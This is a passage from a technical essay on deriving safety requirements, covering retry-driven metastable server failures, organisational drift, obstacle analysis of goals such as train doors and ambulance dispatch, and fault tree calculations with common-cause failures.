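At exactly 25% the queue would never shrink, so the requirement needs a margin, and the size of the margin determines how fast the service recovers. If clients limit retries to 20%, demand is 960 and a full queue shrinks by 40 requests a second. It takes 75 seconds to get down to 2,000, at which point the wait is two seconds and answers begin to arrive in time. With a limit of 10%, demand is 880 and the same recovery takes 25 seconds. A complete requirement might read:

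> Clients shall limit retries to 10% of new requests while sending up to 800 new requests a second. After a freeze of up to ten minutes, the service shall again answer new requests within two seconds, starting no later than 60 seconds after the server resumes work.

To check this, a tester repeats the freeze at full load and times the recovery. The requirement has to state the load because limiting retries is not enough. At 950 new requests a second, retries that add 10% bring demand to 1,045 and overload the server again.

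*Handling Overload* describes a limit like this at Google, where each client retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. If the only limit were three attempts per request, the load could almost triple in the worst case. The 10% limit keeps the load to about 1.1 times its original level.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave such failures a common framework. A failure is metastable if a temporary trigger starts it and a feedback loop keeps it going after the trigger is gone. In the example, the freeze is the trigger and the retries are the loop.

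Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, then added one from inside Twitter. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations, and the outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration change, or unnoticed bugs. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade. Huang and colleagues were looking for this pattern and often had to judge from sparse descriptions, so their study establishes that metastable failures recur, but not what share of all outages they cause.

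The effects of an outage can last long after its cause even without a feedback loop. In October 2025, AWS's DynamoDB database service produced errors for just under three hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), those errors ended at 2:40 a.m., but the overall disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains part of the delay. EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, stored the results of its server checks in DynamoDB. While those results were missing, the leases EC2 used to keep track of its servers began to expire. A test that ended when the database came back would have missed most of the disruption.

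Retries are only part of the explanation. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Its clients time out after nine seconds and retry up to three times. They raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned it to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds later. When they instead reduced the load to 8 after the spike, the server recovered quickly, even though its clients could still retry.

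Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace the problem to parts that each behave sensibly alone. A client that gets no response tries again, and a server with a full queue works through it. Together, the retries and the full queue sustain each other. They consider shedding load, the standard response, inferior to changing the order of work. In their simulated server, having clients wait longer after each failed attempt was enough. They think having the server put new requests ahead of retries is even better, because it avoids the extra waiting.

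This raises a difficulty for the argument from pressure to property, because the same failure now suggests at least four different properties:

| Protected property | Requirement for the imaginary server | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh requests plus retries stay below capacity | Clients keep retries to 10% of fresh requests | Some requests fail that another attempt would have saved |
| Even the most retries possible stay below capacity | The server accepts fewer than 250 fresh requests a second | Three quarters of the capacity is normally idle |
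| The server does no work that will arrive too late | The server discards requests that clients have given up on | It has to know and check every deadline |
| Fresh requests never wait behind retries | Retries go into a separate queue, which the server empties last | Retries may wait a long time |

Huang and colleagues prove that a system cannot get stuck if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest possible amplification, which here is 1,000 divided by 4, or 250.

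The test shows that none of these four properties held and that any one of them would have prevented this failure, so engineers still have to choose which to require. It helps to ask which other failures each property would prevent. Suppose a slow disk halves the server's capacity to 500 requests a second. New requests alone would then exceed that capacity, so a limit on retries would not stop the queue from filling up, and every answer would be late. A server that discards expired requests would still give about 500 useful answers a second. There is a good case for adopting both properties, then repeating the freeze to check that they work together.

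### Pressure on people

Few companies would pay for the safest of these options, running at a quarter of capacity. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If its operators add a cache, a store of recent answers that handles 90% of requests, they can serve 3,000 a second with the same database. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. The operators accept this risk because the alternative is much less efficient.

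In a blog post, Brooker (2021) said he thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated the novelty of their framework, since people in control engineering and health care already knew of such problems. What they wrote about organisations also reminded him of Rasmussen. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described work as movement within a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and people can no longer do the work safely beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both tend to move the work towards the third boundary.

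Several layers of protection can make this drift harder to notice, because nothing visible happens when someone skips one safeguard while the others still work. Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Its operators had also moved it to a port with a different berth, and crews were short of time. People in separate departments had made these decisions, each trying to save money or time without seeing the combined effect.

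When the sensors disagree, the train's controller keeps the doors locked until a member of staff resets the check. An inspection takes 20 minutes, but a reset takes five seconds. A guard on a late train resets the check without inspecting anything, and the journey goes normally because sensor B still works. A few months later, everyone does this. The alert was supposed to cut the time in which B could fail from 1,000 hours to one, but skipping the inspection raises it back to 1,000.

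Engineers have to look for drift that has already begun, because they cannot keep increasing the pressure on staff until a passenger falls out. Rasmussen's method is to identify everyone whose decisions affect the hazard, then find out what each is trying to achieve and what each can see of the safety limits. For the train, an engineer could compare the log of resets with the workshop's records. If most resets have no matching inspection, the assumption that staff inspect before they reset is false. The designers could require the controller to accept one reset on the spot, so that passengers can get out. After that, it would accept only a code that the workshop issues once it has tested both sensors.

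Rasmussen's account also complicates the last step of the procedure, in which engineers add a margin. He expects people to adapt to a wider margin and use it up, citing radar and anti-lock brakes. He would prefer to make the limits visible and let people practise working near them. In the depot, that could mean a screen listing every train with an uninspected sensor.

Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from accident investigations, where it is easy to see any earlier cost saving as a step towards disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, but the simulation is based on his model, so it mainly confirms that his account is consistent. Accident reports cannot show how often companies under the same pressure do not drift.

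### What a passed test leaves open

A sensor that passes the cold test may still fail in salt spray, or when it is both cold and shaking. Testing every combination of three pressures at five levels each takes 125 tests. Alvaro and colleagues say that a single load test can take a day or more to set up and run, so engineers cannot try every combination of settings.

In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) start by searching a simplified mathematical model. The model can show in milliseconds where a server is likely to get stuck, and engineers then run the slow tests there. The method combines such models with simulators and with emulators that imitate the real service. The models leave out a great deal, so Alvaro and colleagues still check the predictions by simulation.

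Farahbakhsh and colleagues replace some tests with proof. They define an adversary, an imaginary opponent who can impose certain shocks on the system, and prove that the system recovers from anything this adversary does. They applied the method to a large gaming platform where the number of active servers had kept swinging up and down, and designed a new program to manage the servers. Their proof did not depend on knowing which fault had caused the swings, so one proof can cover failures that no tester thought of, provided that the adversary is realistic and the real program matches the model. They expect new adversaries to expose new weaknesses, as attackers do in computer security and red teams do for AI models.

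Tests can also cause the failures they are meant to prevent. At Twitter, a peak load test on a busy day pushed a core service into a metastable failure. Requests piled up in memory, so the software spent more time clearing memory, which slowed it down and made more requests pile up. The success rate fell until engineers had shed enough load, and it stayed below target for many minutes until the service restarted. Google's engineers still see value in testing with real traffic, because artificial traffic may not reveal the true limits, but they advise testing on a small part of the service and keeping spare capacity ready.

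Some dangers arise even when a system is under no pressure. Engineers could stress every part of a train without learning that its doors should stay shut when it stops on a viaduct.

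## How can the failures that matter be derived from the goal itself?

Train doors that open on a viaduct are a problem because people want passengers to stay inside between stations. An engineer who writes this down as a goal can ask what would violate it, whether or not any part breaks. Obstacle analysis does this systematically. Colin Potts introduced the idea of obstacles in 1995 and looked for them informally, by exploring scenarios. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), turned the idea into a method based on logic. They had noticed that first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. For example, "An ambulance arrives promptly" doesn't allow for ambulances that break down.

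### Goals and facts

A goal describes how things should be, such as "whenever the train moves, the doors are closed", and people can negotiate or weaken it. They cannot do this with a domain fact, such as "a locked wheel does not turn", because it is true whatever the software does.

Engineers split a goal into smaller ones until each is the job of a single agent, which may be a person, a device or a program. Van Lamsweerde (2012), in *Risk-Driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, also uses train doors as an example. He splits the goal into three, for a train with one speed sensor:

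- The sensor's reading is above zero exactly when the train's speed is above zero.
- The controller sets the doors to "closed" whenever the reading is above zero.
- The doors are closed exactly when the controller has set them to "closed".

A train moves exactly when its speed is above zero, so these three goals guarantee the original goal. Only the second is a requirement on the software. The other two are assumptions about devices, which the software generally cannot enforce. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend looking for obstacles to these smallest goals, because it is easier to see precisely how they could fail.

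### What counts as an obstacle

Call the goal G, the domain facts D, and some condition O. The condition is an obstacle to the goal if it passes two tests:

1. **O, D ⊨ ¬G.** If the condition occurs and the facts are true, it follows that the goal is violated.
2. **O, D ⊭ false.** The condition does not contradict the facts, so it could really happen.

The second test removes impossible cases. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give the example of a device whose alarm must sound if the pressure gets too low while it is running. Low pressure with no alarm while the device is both running and starting up would violate this goal, but it is not an obstacle because the device cannot be in both states at once.

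The first test removes failures that don't matter to the goal. The sensor that sticks at 5 km/h, for example, is an obstacle to letting passengers off at stations, but not to keeping the doors closed on a moving train.

### Working back from an open door

In logical notation, the door goal is □(moving → closed): at every moment, if the train is moving, its doors are closed. Its negation is ◊(moving ∧ ¬closed): at some moment, the train is moving and its doors are not closed. This negation is already an obstacle, but it is too vague to act on. The analyst therefore looks for a fact of the form "if X, then the doors are not closed", puts X in place of the open doors, and repeats the step with whatever leads to X. For the invented train with two sensors, the steps might be:

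| Fact | Obstacle after using the fact |
|---|---|
| None yet | The train is moving and its doors are open |
| If the controller releases the lock, the motor opens the doors | The train is moving and the controller releases the lock |
| If a passenger requests to open and both sensors read zero, the controller releases the lock | The train is moving, a passenger requests to open, and both sensors read zero |
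| A sensor at −31 °C or colder reads zero | The train is moving, a passenger requests to open, and both sensors are at −31 °C or colder |

Each row implies the one above it, so the last row implies that a door is open on a moving train. Other facts lead to other obstacles. A locked wheel makes its sensor read zero, so hard braking that locks both wheels is another way to reach the third row. A passenger who forces a door hard enough can open it, and that obstacle involves no sensor. Together, these obstacles form a tree with the negated goal at the top.

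A design change can alter the facts that make a failure an obstacle. For example, if the controller remembers disagreements between the sensors, as it must under the requirement from row A-03 of the worksheet, two false zeros are an obstacle only if they begin within 200 ms of each other.

The analyst must still apply the second test. If someone relies on the weather records and lists "it never gets colder than −28 °C here" as a fact, the obstacle in the last row is removed because it contradicts that fact. Removing it would be a mistake, since a colder night could still come, but logic alone can't reveal the error.

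Analysts can also look for failures without formulas, using rules of thumb from Van Lamsweerde and Letier. One is to ask, for any agent that needs information, whether that information could be missing, late or wrong. Wrong information may be corrupted, out of date, or about something else. For the door controller, out-of-date information could come from a sensor that keeps sending its last reading, zero, after the train has left the platform. These rules are easier to use than the logic but less accurate, and they cannot guarantee a complete list.

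### When is the list complete?

A list of obstacles O₁ to Oₙ is complete if **¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, D ⊨ G**. This means that the goal G holds if none of the listed obstacles occurs and the facts D are true.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this limitation with an example based on a real aircraft incident. The software was supposed to enable reverse thrust when the plane was moving on the runway. It inferred this movement from the turning of the wheels, so it relied on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the plane moves on the runway. If the analysts know that wheels turn only when they are out, not blocked and not aquaplaning (skimming over a film of water), they can derive three obstacles to this assumption, one from each condition.

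The list of three failures is complete only if the analysts also know a fourth fact, that wheels on a moving plane always turn when they are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. Without this fact, the analysts can't conclude that the wheels will turn whenever none of the three failures occurs.

A list of obstacles is therefore complete only relative to the stated facts. An analyst who had never heard of aquaplaning might state that wheels always turn if they are out and unblocked, and then prove that a list of two obstacles is complete. The proof would be valid, but the plane could still fail to brake on a wet runway. Van Lamsweerde calls aquaplaning the "Warsaw obstacle" in his account of the Airbus A320's braking logic.

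The condition is still useful because it identifies which fact somebody has to vouch for. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also use it to extend a list of obstacles. They add the candidate "the goal is violated although none of the listed obstacles has occurred" and ask whether the facts rule it out. For the train, an engineer would imagine a door open at speed when the sensors are right and nobody has forced anything, and might then think of a broken lock bolt.

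Software can do part of this work, and van Lamsweerde describes a tool for it that he and others published in 2012. For the goal that a train stops at a stop signal, the tool first finds one sequence of events that violates the goal, such as a driver ignoring the signal, and one that satisfies it. A learning program then works out a general condition that separates the two, here "the signal is at stop and the driver is unresponsive". The tool rules out that obstacle and repeats the search until it finds no more violations. It works only from the facts that people give it, so it cannot find aquaplaning unless those facts include water.

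### Ways to resolve an obstacle

Van Lamsweerde and Letier list several ways to deal with an obstacle. The published examples below come from their paper and van Lamsweerde's slides.

| Response | Published example | Example for the train doors |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the goal | Detect that a plane is on the runway by its weight, not by its turning wheels | Release the doors when a beacon confirms that the train is standing at a platform |
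| Give the task to another agent | A computer at the station calculates safe acceleration, instead of the one on the train | The guard releases the doors, instead of the controller |
| Prevent the obstacle | An automatic brake stops trains from exceeding the speed limit | A heater keeps both sensors above −20 °C |
| Weaken the goal | Each sector of airspace has a controller on duty, or the next sector gets a warning | The doors are closed whenever the train moves faster than 3 km/h |
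| Restore the goal after a violation | If a paper for review gets lost, the journal sends it again | If a door opens on a moving train, the motor closes it within two seconds |
| Reduce the harm | If too much water flows into a mine, an alarm sounds and the miners leave | If a door opens on a moving train, an alarm sounds and the train brakes |

They also suggest making an obstacle rarer, as libraries do by fining people for late returns, and leaving minor obstacles alone.

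Some of these overlap with the five responses to a row in an FMEA worksheet. The first two are harder to find from a worksheet, because it describes a design that already exists. Designers can move a task from the software to the guard only while they are still deciding what the software will do. This is van Lamsweerde and Letier's main argument for handling exceptions at the level of goals rather than leaving them to programmers.

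Each response to an obstacle brings new goals, which have obstacles of their own. Using weight to detect a landing avoids the aquaplaning problem, but on the Tupolev in Moscow the switches did not register the weight after a soft touchdown. Analysts therefore repeat the process until they consider the remaining obstacles acceptable.

### London's ambulances

The London Ambulance Service's computerised dispatch system had two major failures in October and November 1992. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed its goals from the inquiry report. One goal was to mobilise, within three minutes of a call, an ambulance that could reach the scene within 11 minutes. Mobilising means giving the ambulance a crew and the right destination. They divided the work among agents including the dispatch software, the radio network, the printers at ambulance stations, the data terminals in the vehicles, and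 the crews.

One way to find obstacles to an ambulance arriving within 11 minutes is to ask what has to remain true on the way. The ambulance must stay assigned to the incident, and it must keep getting closer. Negating the first condition gives obstacles such as a crew that forgets or confuses its destination. Negating the second gives breakdowns, traffic jams, diversions and crews lost in unfamiliar areas.

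They then worked out possible requirements, including these:

| Obstacle | What happened in London | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A different ambulance takes the printed order | Crews took different vehicles from the ones the software had allocated | The crew reports the swap to the radio operator, who updates the system |
| A crew presses the wrong button to acknowledge an order | Crews pressed buttons in the wrong order | The terminal signals an error if the button is not the expected one |
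| A crew gets lost in an unfamiliar area | The new system had dropped the policy of using local ambulances | The software allocates ambulances within their own division of the city |
| A crew overlooks an order on its terminal | No case listed | The terminal sounds a signal; if nobody responds, the service allocates the call again |

The service could handle the first obstacle in several other ways. It could prevent an ambulance from leaving the station unless its own terminal had received the order. It could leave the address off the printed order, so that only the terminal in the right vehicle showed it, although this would be risky if terminals often broke down. Or it could let crews choose their vehicle, so that a swap would no longer be a violation.

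The obstacles covered all the problems in the two failures, and many that did not occur. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because van Lamsweerde and Letier built their model from the report on those same failures. A comparison using a meeting-scheduling system is more convincing. Their method produced all 17 obstacles that Potts had found informally, plus a dozen more, though the count does not show that the extra dozen were worth finding.

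When the list is long, writing every exception into the main goals would also make them almost unreadable. A later model of the London system had 42 goals, 71 obstacles and 30 goals that served as countermeasures. *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2014) proposes keeping each ideal goal as it is and attaching the exceptions separately, in the form "except if this obstacle occurs, then do that". In the London model, 34 exceptions were attached to only seven goals.

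### Goals that can sometimes fail

No ambulance service can arrive on time for every call. The standard for London required an ambulance at the scene within 14 minutes in 95% of cases. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013), in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, extended the method to goals that must hold in only a given percentage of cases. Experts estimate how often the most specific obstacles occur, and the analyst uses these estimates to calculate how often the goal will hold. The severity of the violation is the required percentage minus the calculated one.

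In the example, 20% of mobilised ambulances go to areas the crew does not know, and 10% have a satellite navigation device that is not working. Crews with both problems get lost 95% of the time, so 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95, or 1.9%, of mobilised ambulances get lost. Another 2% get stuck in traffic and 0.5% break down. Nearly all of these arrive late. The chance of avoiding all three kinds of delay is 0.981 × 0.980 × 0.995, so 95.7% of mobilised ambulances arrive in time.

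The service also has to choose an ambulance in time, which it does in 98% of cases, and mobilise it in time, which works out at 98.9%. The paper gives 98.4% for mobilisation, but its final result is right. The overall success rate is 0.98 × 0.989 × 0.957 = 92.8%, which is 2.2 percentage points below the standard.

The calculation also helps in choosing what to fix. If the service faced only one of the three obstacles, it would still meet the standard, though only just if that obstacle were getting lost or traffic rather than breakdowns. Any two together bring it below 95%, so eliminating just one of the three is not enough.

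These results depend on the obstacles being independent, much as the safety of the train doors depends on sensors A and B being independent. If navigation devices failed only in areas that crews do not know, 10% of ambulances would have both problems instead of 2%, and the overall result would fall from 92.8% to about 86%.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tested the method on a design for a carpooling service that was supposed to serve 95% of ride requests. Their model had 39 goals and 98 obstacles, 63 of them at the most specific level. They calculated a success rate of 28%. Many of the obstacles were individually rare, but a ride succeeds only if it avoids all of them.

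The most frequent obstacle was drivers getting stuck in traffic, which happened in 10% of cases and on its own put the service 5 percentage points below its target. Drivers got lost in only 6% of cases, but this did more damage, putting the service 6.6 points below target on its own, because a driver can get lost both on the way to the passenger and on the way to the destination. Six obstacles were each enough to make the service miss its target, as were 63 pairs of the remaining obstacles.

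The estimates came from the carpooling experience of the researchers and their colleagues, so the 28% is not a reliable forecast. The test mainly shows that the calculation can rank dozens of obstacles, and that ranking them by frequency alone would be misleading. Such estimates may also be biased or rest on sparse or outdated data. Cailliau (2018) later addressed this in *Software Requirements Engineering* by having experts also state how uncertain they are, and including that uncertainty in the calculated result for the goal.

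### What the method depends on

The main advantage of obstacle analysis is that it gives a reason for including each failure. An FMEA worksheet for the train includes the silent door chime because the chime is a part. A tree of obstacles to the door goal omits the chime and traces each false zero step by step to an open door. The analysis also treats people as agents. If one of the goals is "staff inspect a sensor before they reset the check", negating it identifies the case where a guard on a late train resets the check without inspecting the sensor.

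But someone must first state the right goal. "Whenever the train moves, the doors are closed" still holds when the train is stopped on the viaduct with its doors open, so no obstacle to that goal will reveal the danger. Van Lamsweerde also gives a stricter goal, that the doors stay closed between one platform and the next. The negation of this goal is a train between platforms with an open door. Working back from that negation through the same facts about the lock and the controller leads to the stop on the viaduct.

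The stricter goal can conflict with the goal of letting passengers escape, because they may have to get out between platforms if a carriage fills with smoke. The two goals then conflict even if no obstacle to either one occurs. Van Lamsweerde and Letier handle such conflicts in a separate analysis, and warn that a goal added to resolve an obstacle may interfere with other goals.

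## What requirements does a fault tree produce?

Fault trees look much like the trees that van Lamsweerde and Letier derive from a negated goal. A fault tree also separates causes that can do harm alone from causes that do harm only in combination, and well-established arithmetic covers both cases. Engineers can use this arithmetic to derive limits on how often each part may fail and how many failures two parts may share.

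### A tree for the doors

Take the event "a door opens while the train is moving", on the invented train as its designers first drew it, without the check that compares the sensors. A door can open because the controller, given a request and two zero readings, releases the lock, or because the lock gives way by itself. Passengers often press the button early, so the analyst assumes that a request is always present, which can only make the result too pessimistic. What remains is a small tree:

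- A door opens while the train is moving (OR)
  - Both sensors read zero (AND)
    - Sensor A reads zero
    - Sensor B reads zero
  - The lock releases by itself

The first line is the top event. The three events that the analyst doesn't break down further are the basic events, and AND and OR are the gates that connect the events. The event above an AND gate occurs only if every event directly below the gate occurs, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one event directly below that gate does.

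A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. Two false zeros and a broken lock form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the broken lock alone causes the top event. The tree's two minimal cut sets are the pair of false zeros and the broken lock by itself.

In a tree this small, that is clear without a method. For larger trees, analysts write an equation for each gate and substitute one into another until only basic events are left. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, does this for a pressure tank and gets five single events and 24 pairs. It then stops listing some causes of each part's failure separately, which reduces the list to three single events and ten pairs.

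### The arithmetic

Suppose that on any trip each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false zero, and the lock has a 1 in 10 million chance of releasing by itself. The first figure could come from a formula in the handbook. If only periodic inspections can reveal that a part is broken, the average fraction of time it is broken is λT/2, where λ is its failure rate and T is the time between inspections. The formula uses T/2 because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two inspections. Sensor A gives 20 false zeros in a million hours, so with an inspection every 100 hours the fraction is 0.00002 × 100 / 2, or 10⁻³. The driver would notice a false zero from B sooner, because the speed display uses B, but using the same figure for both sensors is simpler and conservative.

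If the basic events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

An OR gate adds them, at least approximately:

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

A door would open on a moving train about once in 900,000 trips, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per trip. If the railway's target is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ per trip, the design meets it.

The addition is approximate because it counts a trip twice if the sensors and the lock both fail on it. The chance of that is 10⁻¹³, which is too small to matter here. According to Vesely and colleagues, this "rare event approximation" is generally within 10% of the true value as long as the total is below 0.1, and any error overstates the probability of failure. The approximation is less accurate when failures are common. In their survey *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga (2015) give the example of ten independent cut sets with a probability of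 0.1 each. Adding them gives 1, a certain failure, but the true probability is 0.65.

The accuracy of the inputs is a bigger worry. The handbook recommends thinking about failure rates in orders of magnitude, and remarks that nobody believes extreme precision in a fault tree. The train's margin is much smaller than an order of magnitude. If each sensor's figure were 1.4 × 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻³, the total would be about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the design would miss its target. The calculation is more reliable for comparing parts of the tree. For example, the pair of sensors contributes 91% of the total and the lock only 9%, so the budget is better spent on the sensors than on the lock.

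### What each cut set asks for

If a cut set contains only one event, that single failure is enough to cause the top event. Engineers can add a second part, so that both have to fail, or remove the failure mode. For the lock, they might add a second bolt to each door. If the designers are worried that a broken spring would release the bolt, they might instead use one that gravity holds in place.

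Whether they must do either depends on how the railway wrote its rules. Some design rules state that no single component may cause the system to fail, which Vesely and colleagues point out is equivalent to the tree having no cut sets of size one. The train violates that rule but meets the numerical target, because the lock uses up only 5% of it. A decent argument for having both rules is that 10⁻⁷ is an estimate, and the railway would have to run tens of millions of trips to check it.

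A cut set with more than one event leads to a requirement that the events be independent. When each part fails with a probability of about 10⁻³, single events contribute 10⁻³, pairs 10⁻⁶ and triples 10⁻⁹. Redundancy is attractive because each extra part seems to make the system a thousand times safer, but these figures hold only if the parts fail independently.

The effect of an extra part also depends on how the designers connect it. Suppose they add a third sensor, C, to reduce door jams and use a majority vote, so the lock releases when any two of the three sensors read zero. One sensor stuck at 5 km/h can no longer keep passengers on board. But any of three pairs (A and B, A and C, B and C) can now open a door on a moving train by wrongly reading zero, so the total rises to 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ and misses the target. If the designers instead require all three sensors to read zero, the sensors'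 contribution falls to 10⁻⁹, but the doors jam more often.

Ruijters and Stoelinga also describe the reverse of a cut set, the minimal path set, which is a smallest set of parts that prevents the top event as long as none of them fails. The train with two sensors has two minimal path sets, sensor A with the lock and sensor B with the lock. Path sets are closer than cut sets to a question engineers can ask about a row in an FMEA worksheet, "what had to be true for nobody to get hurt?" The lock is in both path sets, so it always has to hold, but only one of the sensors has to work.

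### One cause, two false zeros

Multiplying 10⁻³ by 10⁻³ assumes that a false zero from A doesn't make one from B more likely. Analysts still usually calculate this way. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) defines a system's unreliability with independent basic events and calls their independence a standard assumption, on the grounds that the gates capture all dependencies. The gates capture only the dependencies that someone has drawn into the tree.

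Engineers usually quantify shared failures with Fleming's beta factor, which is the fraction of a part's failure rate that comes from failures affecting the whole redundant group at once, rather than that part alone. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default model of common cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

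Suppose that beta is 5% for the two sensors. Each sensor now reads zero either because of its own failure, a or b, or because of a shared cause, c. With L for the lock, the tree becomes:

((a or c) and (b or c)) or L

This simplifies to:

(a and b) or c or L

The shared cause appears under both inputs of an AND gate, so it is a cut set by itself. The designers added a second sensor so that no single sensor failure could open a door, but this cause alone can open one. An analyst who works up the tree gate by gate would miss this, because that method multiplies the branches' probabilities as if they were independent. Ruijters and Stoelinga warn about this error with an extreme case, an AND gate with the same event as both inputs. If the event has a probability of 0.1, so does the output, but multiplying gives 0.01.

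| Cut set | No shared failures | 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| A and B fail separately | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One cause affects both | 0 | 50 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The lock releases by itself | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 51 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is now 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 25 times the target, although each sensor still gives a false zero on one trip in 1,000. The shared cause accounts for 98% of the total.

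Several obvious improvements barely reduce the total. Requiring all three sensors to read zero only lowers it from 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ if the sensors are the same model and share the same 5% of failures. That result depends on the beta factor's assumption that a shared cause always makes the whole group fail. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares failure models that give the same results for every pair of parts but differ in how often larger groups fail together. The choice of failure model makes no difference for two sensors but could matter a lot for three.

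The check that stores a disagreement between the sensors reduces the first row of the table to almost zero but doesn't change the second. Sensors ten times more reliable would reduce the total to about 5.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is still more than twice the target.

### How much sharing is acceptable?

The designers can turn the calculation round and ask what share of failures, s, would still meet the target:

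s × 10⁻³ + ((1 − s) × 10⁻³)² + 10⁻⁷ ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁶

The answer is about 0.0009. The tree therefore produces this requirement:

> At most 0.09% of the false zeros from either speed sensor may have a cause that also makes the other sensor read zero.

The independence of A and B was already a protected property, and now it has a numerical limit. That limit is too low to check by counting. To be 95% confident that the share is this low, the railway would have to record about 3,300 false zeros without finding a shared one. That would take a fleet of 1,000 trains, each running ten hours a day, about 23 years.

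So the designers have to replace the number with requirements about particular causes. Vesely and colleagues suggest a systematic search. The analyst lists categories of common cause, such as manufacturer, location, temperature, maintenance and energy source, and records for each part which manufacturer made it, where it is, and so on. Any cut set whose parts all have the same entry in some category is a candidate. This narrows the search considerably, because a cause that disables only some of the parts in a cut set can't bring about the top event by itself. For the train, with one extra category for braking, the search might give:

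| Category | What A and B have in common | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | They are the same model | A and B shall come from different makers and share no circuit design |
| Temperature | Both are under the same carriage | Each shall work down to −40 °C and report a fault below that |
| Energy source | Nothing, since each has its own cable and supply | None |
| Maintenance | One technician adjusts both on the same day | Different technicians shall adjust A and B |
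| Braking | Both count the teeth of braked wheels | One sensor shall be on an axle without brakes |

The maintenance row resembles one of the handbook's examples, an operator who miscalibrates every sensor in the plant. Vesely and colleagues say the most difficult and time-consuming step comes afterwards, when somebody has to decide which candidates are serious. Ruijters and Stoelinga add that no software can find common causes from the tree alone, because those causes depend on things outside the tree, so the search relies on expert judgement and is fairly informal.

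Using different technologies is a popular way to address common causes. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that technical measures can often deal with common causes of hardware and software faults, but are less likely to deal with conditions in which a working sensor performs badly. Using sensors that work on different principles can reduce the common causes of this poor performance but not eliminate them. For instance, a locked wheel doesn't affect a radar that measures speed over the ground, but packed snow might affect both the radar and the wheel sensor.

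*Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) handles fault trees that depend on each other through shared components by splitting the calculation according to the state of those components. If A and B did share a power supply, the analyst would calculate the top event once with the supply working and once with it broken, then weight the two results by how likely each state is. Within each case, the remaining failures are independent again. Fault trees can therefore handle dependence, but only if someone has found it and put it in the model. This method would have missed the sensors' shared sensitivity to cold until someone tested one in a freezer.

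### Dividing up the target

If the total is above the target, engineers can use the tree to give each cut set a budget. Here they might allow 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for separate sensor failures, 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ for shared ones and 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ for the lock. Each budget becomes a requirement on a part or on the people who maintain it, so the lock's supplier doesn't need to know anything about the sensors.

Designers can change the individual budgets as long as the sum stays the same. Suppose that inspecting the sensors every day, or every ten hours of service, reduces each sensor's chance of a false zero to 10⁻⁴. Separate failures then use up only 10⁻⁸, and the share of failures that A and B may have in common rises from 0.09% to about 1.9%, which is still strict but about twenty times higher. The calculation assumes inspections also shorten the shared failures. They would for a corroded connector, but not for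 a cold night or an emergency stop, so the designers would still need the requirements on temperature and braking.

The earlier caution about precision applies to the budget for separate failures. Vesely and colleagues regard results for trees without single-event cut sets as a best case, because they are calculated as if failures were independent. If dependence is significant, they consider the results useful for comparing designs but not as absolute figures. A supplier whose budgets add up to less than the target has shown that the design could meet it, provided the parts behave as assumed.

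### From the tree to the software

The requirements so far concern hardware and maintenance. Programmers also need requirements for the controller, which they can begin to derive by negating the cut sets. A door opens only if both sensors read zero or the lock releases by itself, so no door will open as long as at least one sensor reads above zero and the lock holds.

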